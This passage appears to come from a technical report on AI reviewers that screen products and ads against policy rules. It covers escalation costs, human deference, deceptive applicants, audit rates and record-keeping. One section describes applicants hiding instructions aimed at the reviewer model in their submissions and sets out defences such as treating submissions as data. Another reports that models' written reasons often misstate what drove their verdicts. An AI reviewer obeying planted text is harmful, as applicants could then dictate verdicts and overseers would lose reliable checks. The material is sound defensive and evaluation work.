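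Repeated runs of one model are cheaper than a second model but reveal less, because the model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Hu found that agreement between five runs was a weaker signal of error than the probabilities of the possible answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between runs can be the better calibrated signal even when a panel of different models gives more accurate answers. The main advantage of a second model is that it can expose errors the first model makes with high confidence, which *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) identifies as harder to detect. The second model should also work from different evidence where possible, such as the product's code instead of the form.

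### Conditions, precedents and changes to the policy

A person who receives an escalated case can approve the product, reject it, or approve it on the condition that the applicant changes or limits it. They could require the company in the subscription example to show each prompt for at least three seconds and label it as an offer. Nobody would then need to decide exactly what counts as "subliminal", because the changed product would not fit any reasonable reading of the word.

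That condition lowers *p*. Others lower *M*, for example by restricting a launch to a small group of customers for three months. If this reduced the cost of a missed violation from $200,000 to $10,000, the limit for allowing the product would rise from 0.001 to 0.02. A restricted launch is suitable when the doubt is about a company's own rules. But it cannot make an illegal product lawful, since Article 5 has no exemption for selling to only a few customers, so doubts about the law require a change to the product itself.

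A condition should concern something the applicant controls and someone else can check. For the version of the call-centre tool that analyses only customers, the reviewer could require the seller to separate the two sides of the call before analysis and submit a test recording that proves it. A condition that supervisors will not look at agents' scores would be unsuitable, because the seller doesn't control what its customers do. Each condition also needs a deadline, and the approval should normally lapse if the condition isn't met by then. Meta's product teams verify their own compliance, which is the weakest arrangement when a team is late for a launch.

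Once someone has settled a vague term or a gap, they should record the decision as a precedent. For the original subscription prompts, it might read: "3% of test users noticed the prompts, so they are subliminal. The upgrade costs €4 a month and takes one click to cancel, so the harm is not significant. The prompts are allowed under Article 5(1)(a) but rejected under the provider's policy. Reconsider if the price exceeds €50 or the product targets people in debt." The last sentence shows how far the decision extends.

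Precedents help some models far more than others. Mazzoni and Failla gave two models, Jev and Laya, every rule that applied to a Reddit comment, with or without the five most similar earlier decisions as precedents. In six large communities, Jev named the right rule for 62% of violations with precedents, up from 37% without them, and its accuracy on permitted comments barely changed. Laya named the right rule for only 5.4%, up from 1.6%, and wrongly flagged more permitted comments. On Bluesky posts, precedents raised Jev's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7% and Laya's from 46.5% to 66.0% when the models picked one of two labels. When the models gave a probability instead, precedents again raised Jev's accuracy but lowered Laya's from 62.2% to 50.5%. A company should test each model with and without precedents, in the output format it plans to use.

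If the policy doesn't cover a case, a precedent is only a temporary solution. The policy's owner has to decide whether to permit such products and then write the rule. A company cannot fill a gap in Article 5, but it can ban resignation prediction in its own policy and label the rule as its own choice. Several precedents on the same question are also a sign that the policy needs a new sentence. After any change, the company should rerun the gold set and check which precedents no longer hold under the new wording.

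Experts will still disagree about some cases after all this. In AIReg-Bench, for example, three experts scored the same credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. Asking more experts may only produce a larger split, so one person with authority over the clause should decide. The precedent should include the strongest argument against the decision, so that a later reviewer can tell whether a new case strengthens that argument.

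### Human reviewers who defer to the model

The escalation rule assumed that human reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they approve 5% of the violations they see. A review then costs *H* plus 0.05*pM* on average. With the earlier figures, the threshold for automatic rejection falls from 0.96 to 0.32, because reviewers' mistakes make review more expensive than rejection above that point. Many permitted products would then be rejected without human review.

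People are especially likely to make such mistakes when a model has already suggested an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A review form on which "approve" takes one click and "reject" requires a written explanation would create the same incentive.

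Showing reviewers the model's reasons does not reliably help them. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, including wrong ones. People working with the system were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only its answer and confidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task. A quotation from the submission with a link to its source is much easier to check than a fluent paragraph on why a product is harmless.

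The same review of earlier research reports that people rely less on a model's wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this sequence in an experiment on identifying aircraft. Participants first classify each aircraft, then see a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and then confirm or change their answer. A product reviewer could work the same way, answering the question about each element of the clause before seeing the model's answers. The reviewer would need the full submission, since a summary by the model could leave out the decisive fact.

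This takes longer, so it raises *H*. It makes most sense for clauses where a missed violation is expensive, and the increase hardly matters for those clauses. Raising the cost of a review from $200 to $400 would move the example's limits only to 0.002 and 0.92.

Recording both answers also lets the company measure how much reviewers defer to the model. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a measure of how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. A company should also count how often reviewers keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. A 2025 review of many human-AI systems by Hemmer and colleagues, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), found that people more often relied on AI too little than too much. Telling reviewers to distrust the model could therefore replace one kind of error with the other.

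## When applicants mislead the reviewer

A reviewer model judges the product as the submission describes it, so it can apply every clause correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the description is inaccurate. Some inaccuracies are unintentional, but others come from applicants who know an accurate description would fail and who will try something else if their first attempt doesn't work.

### Kinds of misleading submission

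| Kind | What is wrong | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The applicant misunderstands a question or the product | Documented among company employees |
| Favourable framing | The decisive facts are present, but the wording plays them down | Expected; experiments on whether wording sways models are mixed |
| Omitted facts | The submission leaves out a function, a user group or a data source | Documented in app stores |
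| Split product | Each submission looks harmless, but the parts together form a prohibited product | Expected |
| Change after approval | The applicant alters the product once it has passed | Documented in app stores |
| Repeated resubmission | The applicant submits near-copies until one passes | Documented in advertising |
| Text addressed to the reviewer model | The submission contains instructions meant for the model | Studied in job applications; expected in product review |

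The reviewer should correct a false statement whether it is an error or a lie, and leave any penalty to a person who has proof that the applicant knew the statement was false.

The most useful counts come from app review. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 22,000 of them for hidden or undocumented features. It also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed as ordinary games or utilities and then changed to commit financial fraud. For 2024, Apple (2025) reported over 43,000 rejections for hidden features and over 17,000 removals for changes after approval. Dishonest developers may now prefer to add forbidden functions after approval, but Apple may also have searched harder for such changes in 2025. Neither year's figures include the apps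 Apple failed to catch.

The documented case of repeated resubmission is from Google, where Wallace and colleagues saw batches of similar ads. The evidence on text aimed at the model comes from hiring. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether such text distorts the choice of candidates.

### Meta's model for disguised advertisements

Meta's October 2026 model screens for disguised ads, which keep the illegal material behind a link. Offenders use this tactic partly in response to earlier enforcement. In July, Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) said that removing accounts had increasingly forced offenders to share links to other sites instead.

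Meta now checks where an ad leads as well as what it contains, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Meta can use the findings to block websites and act against the accounts behind the ads. It has also built a "red-team" agent, an AI system that looks for weaknesses in Meta's safeguards before abusers find them. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Meta Deploys AI to Catch Facebook Ads Linked to Child Exploitation*, also mentions tests for evasion tactics.

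InternetUA reports no recall or precision for the new model, and no count of the weaknesses the agent found. It reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026, and that Meta's systems found over 97% of them before any user complained. Those figures cover all such content on Facebook and Instagram in the months before the announcement, so they don't measure the new model's performance. The 97% is also not recall, because the total excludes content that nobody found or reported.

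Google's headline figure has the same limitation. *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* states that Google's systems caught over 99% of policy-violating ads in 2025 before they ran. According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, that percentage is based on the 8.3 billion ads the company blocked or removed. Up to 83 million ads could therefore have run before Google removed them, in addition to any it never identified.

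Outsiders have found failures in Meta's review that involved no disguise, so a model for detecting disguised ads addresses only part of the problem. *Broken Promises*, published in September 2026 by the US non-profit Tech Transparency Project, identified 332 ads that contained child sexual abuse images and had passed Meta's review that year. The project reported 129 of them while they were running. Meta replied that 73 did not break its rules and that it had already removed the other 56. It removed one ad and then found an identical one acceptable. The project searched for violations, so its count cannot be used to estimate what share of all violating ads Meta misses.

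Of the 332 ads, 298 led to AI image and video generators in the Apple or Google app stores. Apple told the project that the developers had first submitted compliant apps and only later revealed that the apps could make fake nude pictures. An ad reviewer that trusts an app because a store approved it will also miss what the developer hid from the store.

### Defences and what they cost

Evidence that the applicant does not control helps the reviewer catch errors, flattery and omissions. The reviewer can follow an ad's link, run the behavioural tests described earlier, or ask a customer what the product does. A demonstration account that the applicant prepared is still under the applicant's control. The tests also have to go beyond the opening page, since one app that Tech Transparency Project examined opened on an innocuous page before showing sexual templates. These checks take time and delay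 honest applicants, so it makes sense to check only the claims that would change the verdict if false.

Treating the submission as data is the main defence against text addressed to the model. A reviewer model receives its instructions and the submission as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in the submission as if it were an instruction. The company can mark where the submission begins and ends and tell the model to follow nothing inside it, but this works only if the model complies. It is safer to split the work between two models. The first extracts facts into fixed fields, such as the type of input, and has no power to decide. The second receives only those fields and applies the policy to them. Text addressed to the model could still corrupt a field, but it could no longer set the verdict directly.

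The separation requires an extra model call and loses any detail that has no field. Text addressed to the reviewer should also trigger an escalation, but documentation for AI products often includes prompts written for the product's own model, so a crude filter would flag every honest developer who supplied them.

Identity checks make it harder for a rejected applicant to return under another name. In Australia, verified advertisers accounted for 98% of the ads people saw in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Meta wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by 2026, up from 70% (Tech Times' *Meta Launches Major AI Crackdown on Facebook, Instagram Scams* (2026)). A revenue target can leave many small accounts unverified, including those created for a single prohibited ad.

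Reviewers also have to verify the identity details that applicants give. The news outlet Indicator and the American Sunlight Project found that companies advertising "nudifier" apps on Meta had entered names such as "ddd" and "111" in the disclosures that EU law requires. The disclosures for ads in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate, so the EU result was avoidable. But an applicant whose identity is known can still break the rules. Some of the ads in the Tech Transparency Project's collection listed Meta's own Chinese resellers as the payer. Identity checks also burden small firms and individuals, who may struggle to produce the documents.

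Platforms can add signals from an account's history. Google uses account age, behaviour and campaign patterns, and says it cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80% in 2025. It does not say how many suspensions were still wrong. Honest new firms are most at risk from this defence because they have no account history.

Comparing resubmissions with earlier versions prevents an applicant from exploiting the reviewer's random errors. Suppose a reviewer misses a prohibited product 10% of the time, and rewording the submission produces an independent new verdict. After five attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a reviewer with 90% recall on single submissions would still stop a persistent applicant less than 90% of the time.

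When an applicant resubmits a rejected product, the rejection should stand until a decisive fact changes. A program can compare the facts in the new submission with those in the old one, and search for close matches under other names. Apple already uses AI to analyse how similar apps are and to flag suspicious changes in updates. If only the description has changed, the rejection stands. If the applicant now claims that the product uses transcripts instead of audio, the reviewer needs evidence of the change. An honest firm's product will sometimes match an unrelated rejected one, for instance because both used the same template, so a match should prompt a check, never an automatic rejection.

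The same records help with split products. Each submission should list the other products that its product exchanges data with, and the reviewer should judge connected products as one system. This makes reviews longer and can force a company to reopen an old approval when an applicant submits a new component.

### Testing with paired descriptions

A company can measure how much wording sways its reviewer by describing the same product twice, once plainly and once as favourably as the facts allow. Both versions must include every fact the verdict depends on. For example, if a call-centre tool records audio and the favourable version omits this, the pair tests how the reviewer handles missing facts, and the right verdict changes from "reject" to "escalate". Testing for omissions requires a separate set of pairs.

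Research on legal decisions gives mixed evidence on how large the effect might be. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, kept criminal cases fixed and varied the defendants' backgrounds and courtroom statements, collecting 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors. The simulated jurors were generally more lenient toward defendants whose backgrounds matched their own, and this mattered more than any other factor. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT followed the law in every condition, and making one party sympathetic had no significant effect. The models in Wu's experiment were playing people with political views, while GPT was applying a rule with a definite answer. A product reviewer is probably closer to GPT's situation when the policy clause is precise, and more susceptible to framing when the clause depends on a term such as "significant harm".

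Telling the model to ignore promotional language may not be enough. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), existing remedies, including instructions and step-by-step reasoning, make models only partly robust to framing, or robust only in some settings.

*JANUS* (2026) describes a method that a company could adapt to write the pairs. Models turn the same facts into a neutral text and one that serves an institution's goal. Another model then compares each sentence with its source fact and scores it 1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it works against the goal. In product review, these scores would show whether the plain version is neutral. The same writing tool should produce both versions, because *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) finds that evaluators have preferences unrelated to the candidate's quality.

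Experts should label both versions without knowing that they form a pair. As *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out, different responses to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if a reader could legitimately understand the paraphrases differently. If the experts label the two versions differently, the pair should be rewritten or dropped.

A hypothetical test on 60 prohibited products might give these results:

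| | Favourable version flagged | Favourable version allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version flagged | 47 | 10 | 57 |
| Plain version allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 12 | 60 |

Recall falls from 95% on the plain versions to 80% on the favourable ones. The verdict differed between versions for 11 products, and 10 of those changes favoured the applicant. If framing had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and 10 or more of the 11 would favour the applicant only about 0.6% of the time. Framing therefore almost certainly affects the reviewer, and 80% is the better guide to its recall on real submissions.

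The company should repeat the test on permitted products. A reviewer that rejects anything that sounds like advertising would show no drop in recall, but it would also reject honest firms that describe their products in promotional language.

### How likely detection has to be

The remaining defence is to audit a random sample of approved products in depth. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) prove that, in a simple model where lying takes no effort or money, the only way to keep applicants honest without audits is to ignore everything they report about themselves. Reviewers cannot do that, because facts such as intended use often come only from the applicant.

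An audit deters lying if the expected loss from getting caught is at least as large as the gain from a successful lie. If *G* is the gain, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of detection, the condition is

*pL* ≥ *G*, or *p* ≥ *G* / *L*

Suppose a false claim would gain a firm $50,000, and getting caught would cost it $500,000, including the value of the approval it forfeits. To make lying unprofitable on average, the chance of detection must exceed 50,000 / 500,000, or 10%. If the $500,000 is a penalty on top of losing the $50,000, the total loss is $550,000 and a chance of about 9.1% is enough.

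In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) derive the same condition and define the gain from lying more carefully. The gain is the lower of the value of approval and the cost of qualifying honestly, minus the cost of the lie. If the firm could remove the banned function for $20,000 and lying costs nothing, it gains at most $20,000 by lying, and a 4% chance of detection is enough to deter it.

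In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of its assets at a cost of 0.2, and getting caught faking adds a cost of 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at 20%, so a 40% detection rate is twice what this case requires.

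The chance of detection is lower than the audit rate, because an audit can miss a lie. If audits expose 80% of false claims, a 10% chance of detection requires auditing 12.5% of the products that passed because of a claim nobody verified. A company with 200 such approvals a year would need 25 audits. Estornell and colleagues show that when everyone who meets the standard gets approval, the best policy is to give every applicant who could have gained by lying the same chance of being audited. If the company audited one kind of claim less often, liars would choose that kind.

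That result assumes that every approval is worth the same. If an applicant would gain $200,000 by lying about one product and would still lose $500,000 if caught, the chance of detection has to reach 40%. For this reason, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the rate vary from claim to claim.

Audits sometimes accuse honest applicants, so more auditing is not always better. If 1% of audits of honest firms wrongly found deception, 25 audits a year would produce about one false accusation every four years. Auditing all 200 products would produce two a year, each costing an innocent firm $500,000. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the best level of auditing is the lowest one that deters gaming. In the same model, an auditing firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more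 detection. A company should therefore not set a huge penalty just to save on audits.

Deterrence also depends on whether the applicant suffers the loss. If a banned advertiser can replace its account for $1,000, the formula requires a detection chance of 5,000% to deter a lie worth $50,000, so no amount of auditing would be enough. Identity checks help by making the loss harder to escape, while exemptions from punishment weaken deterrence. The Tech Transparency Project cites Reuters reporting that Meta spares its Chinese resellers punishment for violations, which would leave them with little to lose. Inside a company, nobody fines a product team, and a team judged partly on launch speed may gain more from a quick approval than it would lose from a reprimand.

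The calculation depends on applicants knowing the audit rate and weighing it sensibly. A company should therefore publish the rate, but not which products it will audit. It cannot expect audits to deter a firm that is about to close, or one that believes its own inaccurate description of its product.

### Giving reasons without teaching applicants to pass

A detailed rejection helps honest applicants fix their products, but it also helps dishonest applicants reword the description of a product they haven't changed. Strategic classification, a field between economics and machine learning, studies this problem. *Strategic Classification* (2015), the paper by Hardt and colleagues that introduced the subject, treats it as a game with two moves. The decision-maker chooses a rule, and the applicants then change what the rule measures if approval is worth more to them than the effort or expense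 of the change.

Many firms respond by keeping the rule secret, but applicants can still learn about it from other people's results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention a German project that collected data from the public to reconstruct a secret credit-scoring formula. They define the "price of opacity" as

error when applicants respond to their guess at the rule − error when they respond to the real rule

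If applicants guess the rule slightly wrong, the effect can be large. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and applicants believe it is 69. Many will improve their scores just enough to reach 69, and all of them will fail, including some who would have deserved to pass. In experiments on loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had less information to learn from. Secrecy sometimes helps the firm, but the firm cannot easily predict when, because it does not know what applicants believe.

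Later work also gives reasons to show applicants the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models applicants who cannot see the current rule and respond instead to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case bound on mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where a higher γ gives older rules more weight. At γ = 0.8, the bound can be five times as large.

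Whether publishing the rule helps depends on what applicants change in response. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, model an employer that considers two features of job candidates. One makes people more productive, while the other only tends to accompany talent and is very easy to imitate. Once the employer publishes its rule, weak candidates copy the second feature and it stops being informative. Strong candidates then have to work harder on the first, and under some conditions the employer hires better staff than it would have by keeping the rule secret. The candidates are often worse off. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) likewise concludes that a decision-maker can gain from transparency if the rule rewards real improvement.

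The same distinction applies to product review. Inferring emotions from agents' voices is part of what makes the call-centre tool illegal, so an applicant that removes this function has changed the product as the law requires. The tone of the description, the age of the account and the resemblance to earlier rejections are only clues, which can change while the product stays the same. A rejection should therefore name the relevant clause and element, the deciding fact, and a change that would make the product acceptable. It should not disclose risk scores, thresholds, or the signals that the company uses to detect deception. This is a form of the partial disclosure that *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies as an alternative to revealing everything or nothing. Article 5 is already public, so a company that screens against it can keep only its clues secret.

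When the company names the decisive fact, a dishonest applicant also learns what to lie about. The company can respond by requiring stronger proof of that fact alone. After a rejection for voice analysis, an applicant could not just write "transcripts only" on a new form, but would have to let the reviewer test the changed product with recordings the reviewer chooses. This test would take an honest applicant perhaps an afternoon. Clear reasons also make honest compliance easier, so applicants gain less by lying and the company needs fewer audits to deter them.

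## Keeping records that let a decision be checked

Every verdict needs an audit trail, a stored record that lets someone who took no part in the decision work out how the company reached it. An auditor can prove that an applicant lied only if the company still has the submission that contained the lie. The company also needs the record when a rejected applicant appeals, or when a regulator asks about an approval two years later.

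In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) illustrate the need for such records with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the compliance team has to find out which model version was live, what instructions and settings it had, and who approved them. At many companies, those facts are scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single log that records approvals and waivers, with their reasons, alongside technical events. For product review, that log needs nine items.

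| Item | What to store | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Every file and answer as received, before anyone summarises or converts it | Whether the deciding fact was there to find |
| Policy | The exact text, with its version and interpretations | Whether the verdict was right under the rules of that day |
| Model | The dated version name, reasoning effort and other settings | Which other verdicts may share the same fault |
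| Instructions | The full text sent to the model, not just the template's name | Whether a faulty instruction affected the result |
| Retrieved passages | The clauses and precedents that the search returned, in order | Whether the search missed the decisive clause |
| Findings | Yes, no or unclear for each element, with a quotation and its location | Which step of the review went wrong |
| Verdict | The outcome, and the version of the program that combined the findings | Whether the findings lead to that outcome |
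| Human change | Who changed what, when and why | Whether people correct the model or defer to it |
| Product changes | Later versions, and conditions met or missed | Whether the approval still covers the product on sale |

The policy entry should include any contract terms that change the rules for one customer. Otherwise, a reviewer could check that customer's approval against only the public policy and wrongly record it as a missed violation.

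The log also has to reveal whether anyone has altered it. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. If *e*ₙ is the newest entry, the log can store

*h*ₙ = hash(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

so that each code depends on every earlier entry. Someone who quietly rewrote an old finding would have to recompute every later code. A person with full control of the log could do that, so the company should regularly give the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor. A hash can reveal tampering, but it is no evidence that an entry was true in the first place.

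### A record for the call-centre tool

Suppose the firm's form had described the tool's input only as "call data". A short record of the review might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Submission | No. 397, received 3 November 2026: form, launch plan and design document, stored with hashes |
| Policy | Entry for Article 5(1)(f), version 7, with the Commission's reading of "biometric data" |
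| Model | Dated version name, high reasoning effort, no temperature setting available |
| Instructions | Template 12, full text attached |
| Retrieved passages | Article 3(39); the Commission's call-centre example |
| Supplied in the EU? | Yes: "launch in Ireland and Spain" (launch plan, page 2) |
| Infers emotions? | Yes: "calm, tense, angry" (design document, page 5) |
| Uses biometric data? | Unclear: "call data" (form, question 4) |
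| At work? | Yes: "each agent's side of the call" (design document, page 3) |
| Medical or safety reason? | None claimed |
| Model's verdict | Escalate, because the type of input is unknown |
| Human change | 5 November, company lawyer: reject. The applicant's routing diagram, attached, shows audio reaching the mood model |
| Product changes | 24 November: applicant proposes to use transcripts only; see submission no. 421 |

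A reader of this record can see that the model applied the clause correctly and that the form was at fault. If the Court of Justice rejects the Commission's reading of "biometric data", the reader can use the policy entry to find every verdict that relied on it.

A program should check every quotation against the file it cites, in approvals as well as rejections. The prompt that Majumdar and colleagues used for Bluesky posts required exact excerpts from the policy even when the model found no violation.

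### Why written reasons don't show what caused a verdict

A quotation proves that the evidence exists, but not that the model relied on it. A language model writes its reasons by producing text that plausibly follows from what came before, so reasons written after the verdict may fit it without showing how the model reached it. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the verdict, but may still leave out something that affected the verdict.

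*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant labels affect a model's judgement. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, which in most experiments were paraphrases with the same content. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers first swapped the labels and then revealed the true ones. The models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries had stayed the same. Telling them to reason through set criteria made almost no difference. When they had to write notes with quoted passages and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed only 5% to 22%. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, and the study gives no confidence intervals, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current reviewer would behave. The result still supports finalising the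 findings for each element before a person or program reaches a verdict.

Larger models also give reasons that don't match their behaviour. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and rate the risk of 100 prompts. Each model named the three factors it said had influenced it most. The researchers then changed one factor at a time and reran the decision three times for each change. In 57.6% of the adviser decisions, changing a factor the model had not named altered the result more often than changing at least one of the three it had named. For the risk ratings, which are closer to product review, the figure was 25.8%. The models cited attempts to bypass safeguards more often than any other risk, but openly harmful requests had more effect on their ratings.

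The stated reasons can also be incomplete when the verdict is correct. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on applying written rules in four areas: policy, contracts, regulation and basketball transactions. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers omitted or misstated something in the required grounds. This standard was strict, since it counted an argument that stopped at the first sufficient reason as incomplete, but a company needs the remaining grounds if the first later turns out to be wrong. Other models were poor at spotting the gaps. Given one complete and one incomplete justification, the best of 18 existing evaluators would have scored the complete one higher only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A form that requires an answer for each element is a better safeguard, since a program can detect an empty field.

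Explanations can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that people predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately after reading its explanations, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. The company can therefore treat a written reason as a hypothesis about the verdict and test it.

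### Changing one fact and running the review again

The test that Pawar and colleagues used works for products too. It gives each fact *f* two scores:

- necessity(*f*) = share of runs in which changing only *f* changes the verdict
- sufficiency(*f*) = share of runs in which keeping *f* and removing the other changeable facts preserves the verdict

Article 5(1)(f) applies only if every element is present, so each element should have a necessity close to 1 and a sufficiency close to 0. If the reviewer still rejects a description stripped of everything except the word "emotion", its decision depends on that keyword.

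A company could run the call-centre submission ten times in each of several versions. These results are invented:

| Version | Correct verdict under Article 5(1)(f) | Rejections in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with agents' voices | Reject | 10 |
| Transcripts instead of audio | Allow | 7 |
| Customers' voices only | Allow | 1 |
| Different company name | Reject | 10 |
| "Wellbeing dashboard" instead of "mood monitor" | Reject | 6 |

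This reviewer's verdict depends on whose voice the tool analyses but hardly on the type of input, which has a necessity of only 0.3. If the reviewer cited biometric data in all ten original runs, its stated reasons would be misleading. Changing the product's name should have no effect, yet it changed four verdicts. Repeated runs of the original are also needed, because if the reviewer rejected it only seven times in ten, the other rows would be hard to interpret.

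The tester has to edit every mention of a fact. If the form says "transcripts" but the design document still mentions pitch, the submission contradicts itself and the right verdict becomes escalation. The test can also fail when a product breaks two clauses, because removing one violation leaves the other, so any fact that matters to only one clause appears to have no influence. Checking the product against each clause separately avoids this.

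Fixed names for the facts make the model's stated reasons easier to compare across runs. When Pawar and colleagues had models choose factors from a set list instead of describing them in their own words, the named factors varied less between repeated runs. Their measure of instability fell from 0.93 to 0.24 for the adviser task and from 0.86 to 0.24 for the risk ratings. The element names in the policy can serve as that list.

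A company can also ask the model for the smallest change that would reverse its verdict, make that change, and have the model review the result in a new session. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on film reviews and pairs of sentences, using ten open models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that reversed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points. Asking the model to identify its reasons before editing produced smaller changes that looked more sensible to people but reversed the answer less often, so even a convincing edit needs to be tested.

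### Checking whether the policy affects the verdict

A check can change the policy and keep the case the same. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models, using cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or turned "must" into "must not". Deleting the rule changed 5.3% of verdicts, reversing its obligations changed 7.0%, and replacing it changed 8.2%. The four general-purpose models were 90% to 92% accurate with the rule and almost as accurate without it.

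Much of this probably reflects easy cases. A story about a company that leaked its customers' records looks like a violation whatever rule comes with it. In the small group of cases where deleting the rule made a correct verdict wrong, replacing the rule changed 73% to 100% of verdicts. The standard prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the decisive words were sometimes already missing. The models were older, and none had more than 70 billion parameters. Even so, a high score on a gold set doesn't show that the reviewer is applying the company's policy rather than what it learned about similar rules in training.

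Telling the models to quote the relevant clause before deciding did not fix this. No model became significantly more accurate, and one became 2.8 points less accurate on the cases where changing the rule had never altered the largest model's verdict. The quotation is still useful because it helps a person check the result.

The most useful test for a product reviewer is to change the rule in a way that should reverse the verdict. The transcript version of the call-centre tool is outside Article 5(1)(f) but breaks Anthropic's broader clause on inferring emotions. A reviewer that applies the policy it is given will allow the tool under Article 5(1)(f) and reject it under Anthropic's clause. If it gives the same verdict under both, it is right under one of them only by luck.

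### Extracting a judge's general rules

Single-case tests do not reveal a reviewer's overall habits. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) developed a method for summarising these habits and tested it on two models that screen for harmful text. For each decision, one model proposes concepts that count for and against it. A separate program identifies the words that influenced the decision, and another model discards any concept those words don't support. In one example, a screening model found a request about cutting the heads off fish harmful, and the explanation was that the cutting counted towards harm and the cooking counted against it. The method then merges similar concepts from many decisions into a short set of general rules.

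On seven datasets, the extracted rules matched one judge's decisions 71% to 98% of the time and a second judge's 57% to 97%. The highest figures overstate how well the rules work, because some of the datasets behind them contain only harmful requests. If a judge flagged nearly all of those requests, a rule that labeled everything harmful would match it just as well. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, so it is more like a product queue in which some permitted products resemble prohibited ones. On XSTest, the rules matched 74% of the first judge's decisions and 60% of the second's.

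People found the rules hard to use. Eighteen participants tried to predict the judge's verdicts on ten prompts, and those who had these rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for a simpler method. The extracted rules are better suited to finding faults than to explaining decisions to applicants. If a company found that its reviewer followed a rule like "reject if the product mentions children", its experts could write cases to test that.

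### Running an old review again

The same submission can get a different verdict even if nobody changes anything, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely word. Some reviewers can't use that setting. For example, Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, ran five Claude and GPT-6 models through their vendors' interfaces without temperature control.

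Zero temperature does not guarantee identical results either, because computers round their sums and the order of addition affects the rounding. If each sum is rounded to four significant digits, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,000.4 rounds to 1,000 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally likely words the model writes, and everything after that word may then differ. A single rerun that gives a different verdict therefore doesn't prove that someone altered the record.

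Other differences are avoidable. The search index may have changed, or the provider may have pointed a general model name at a newer model. Storing the full input and the model's dated version name avoids both problems while that model remains available.

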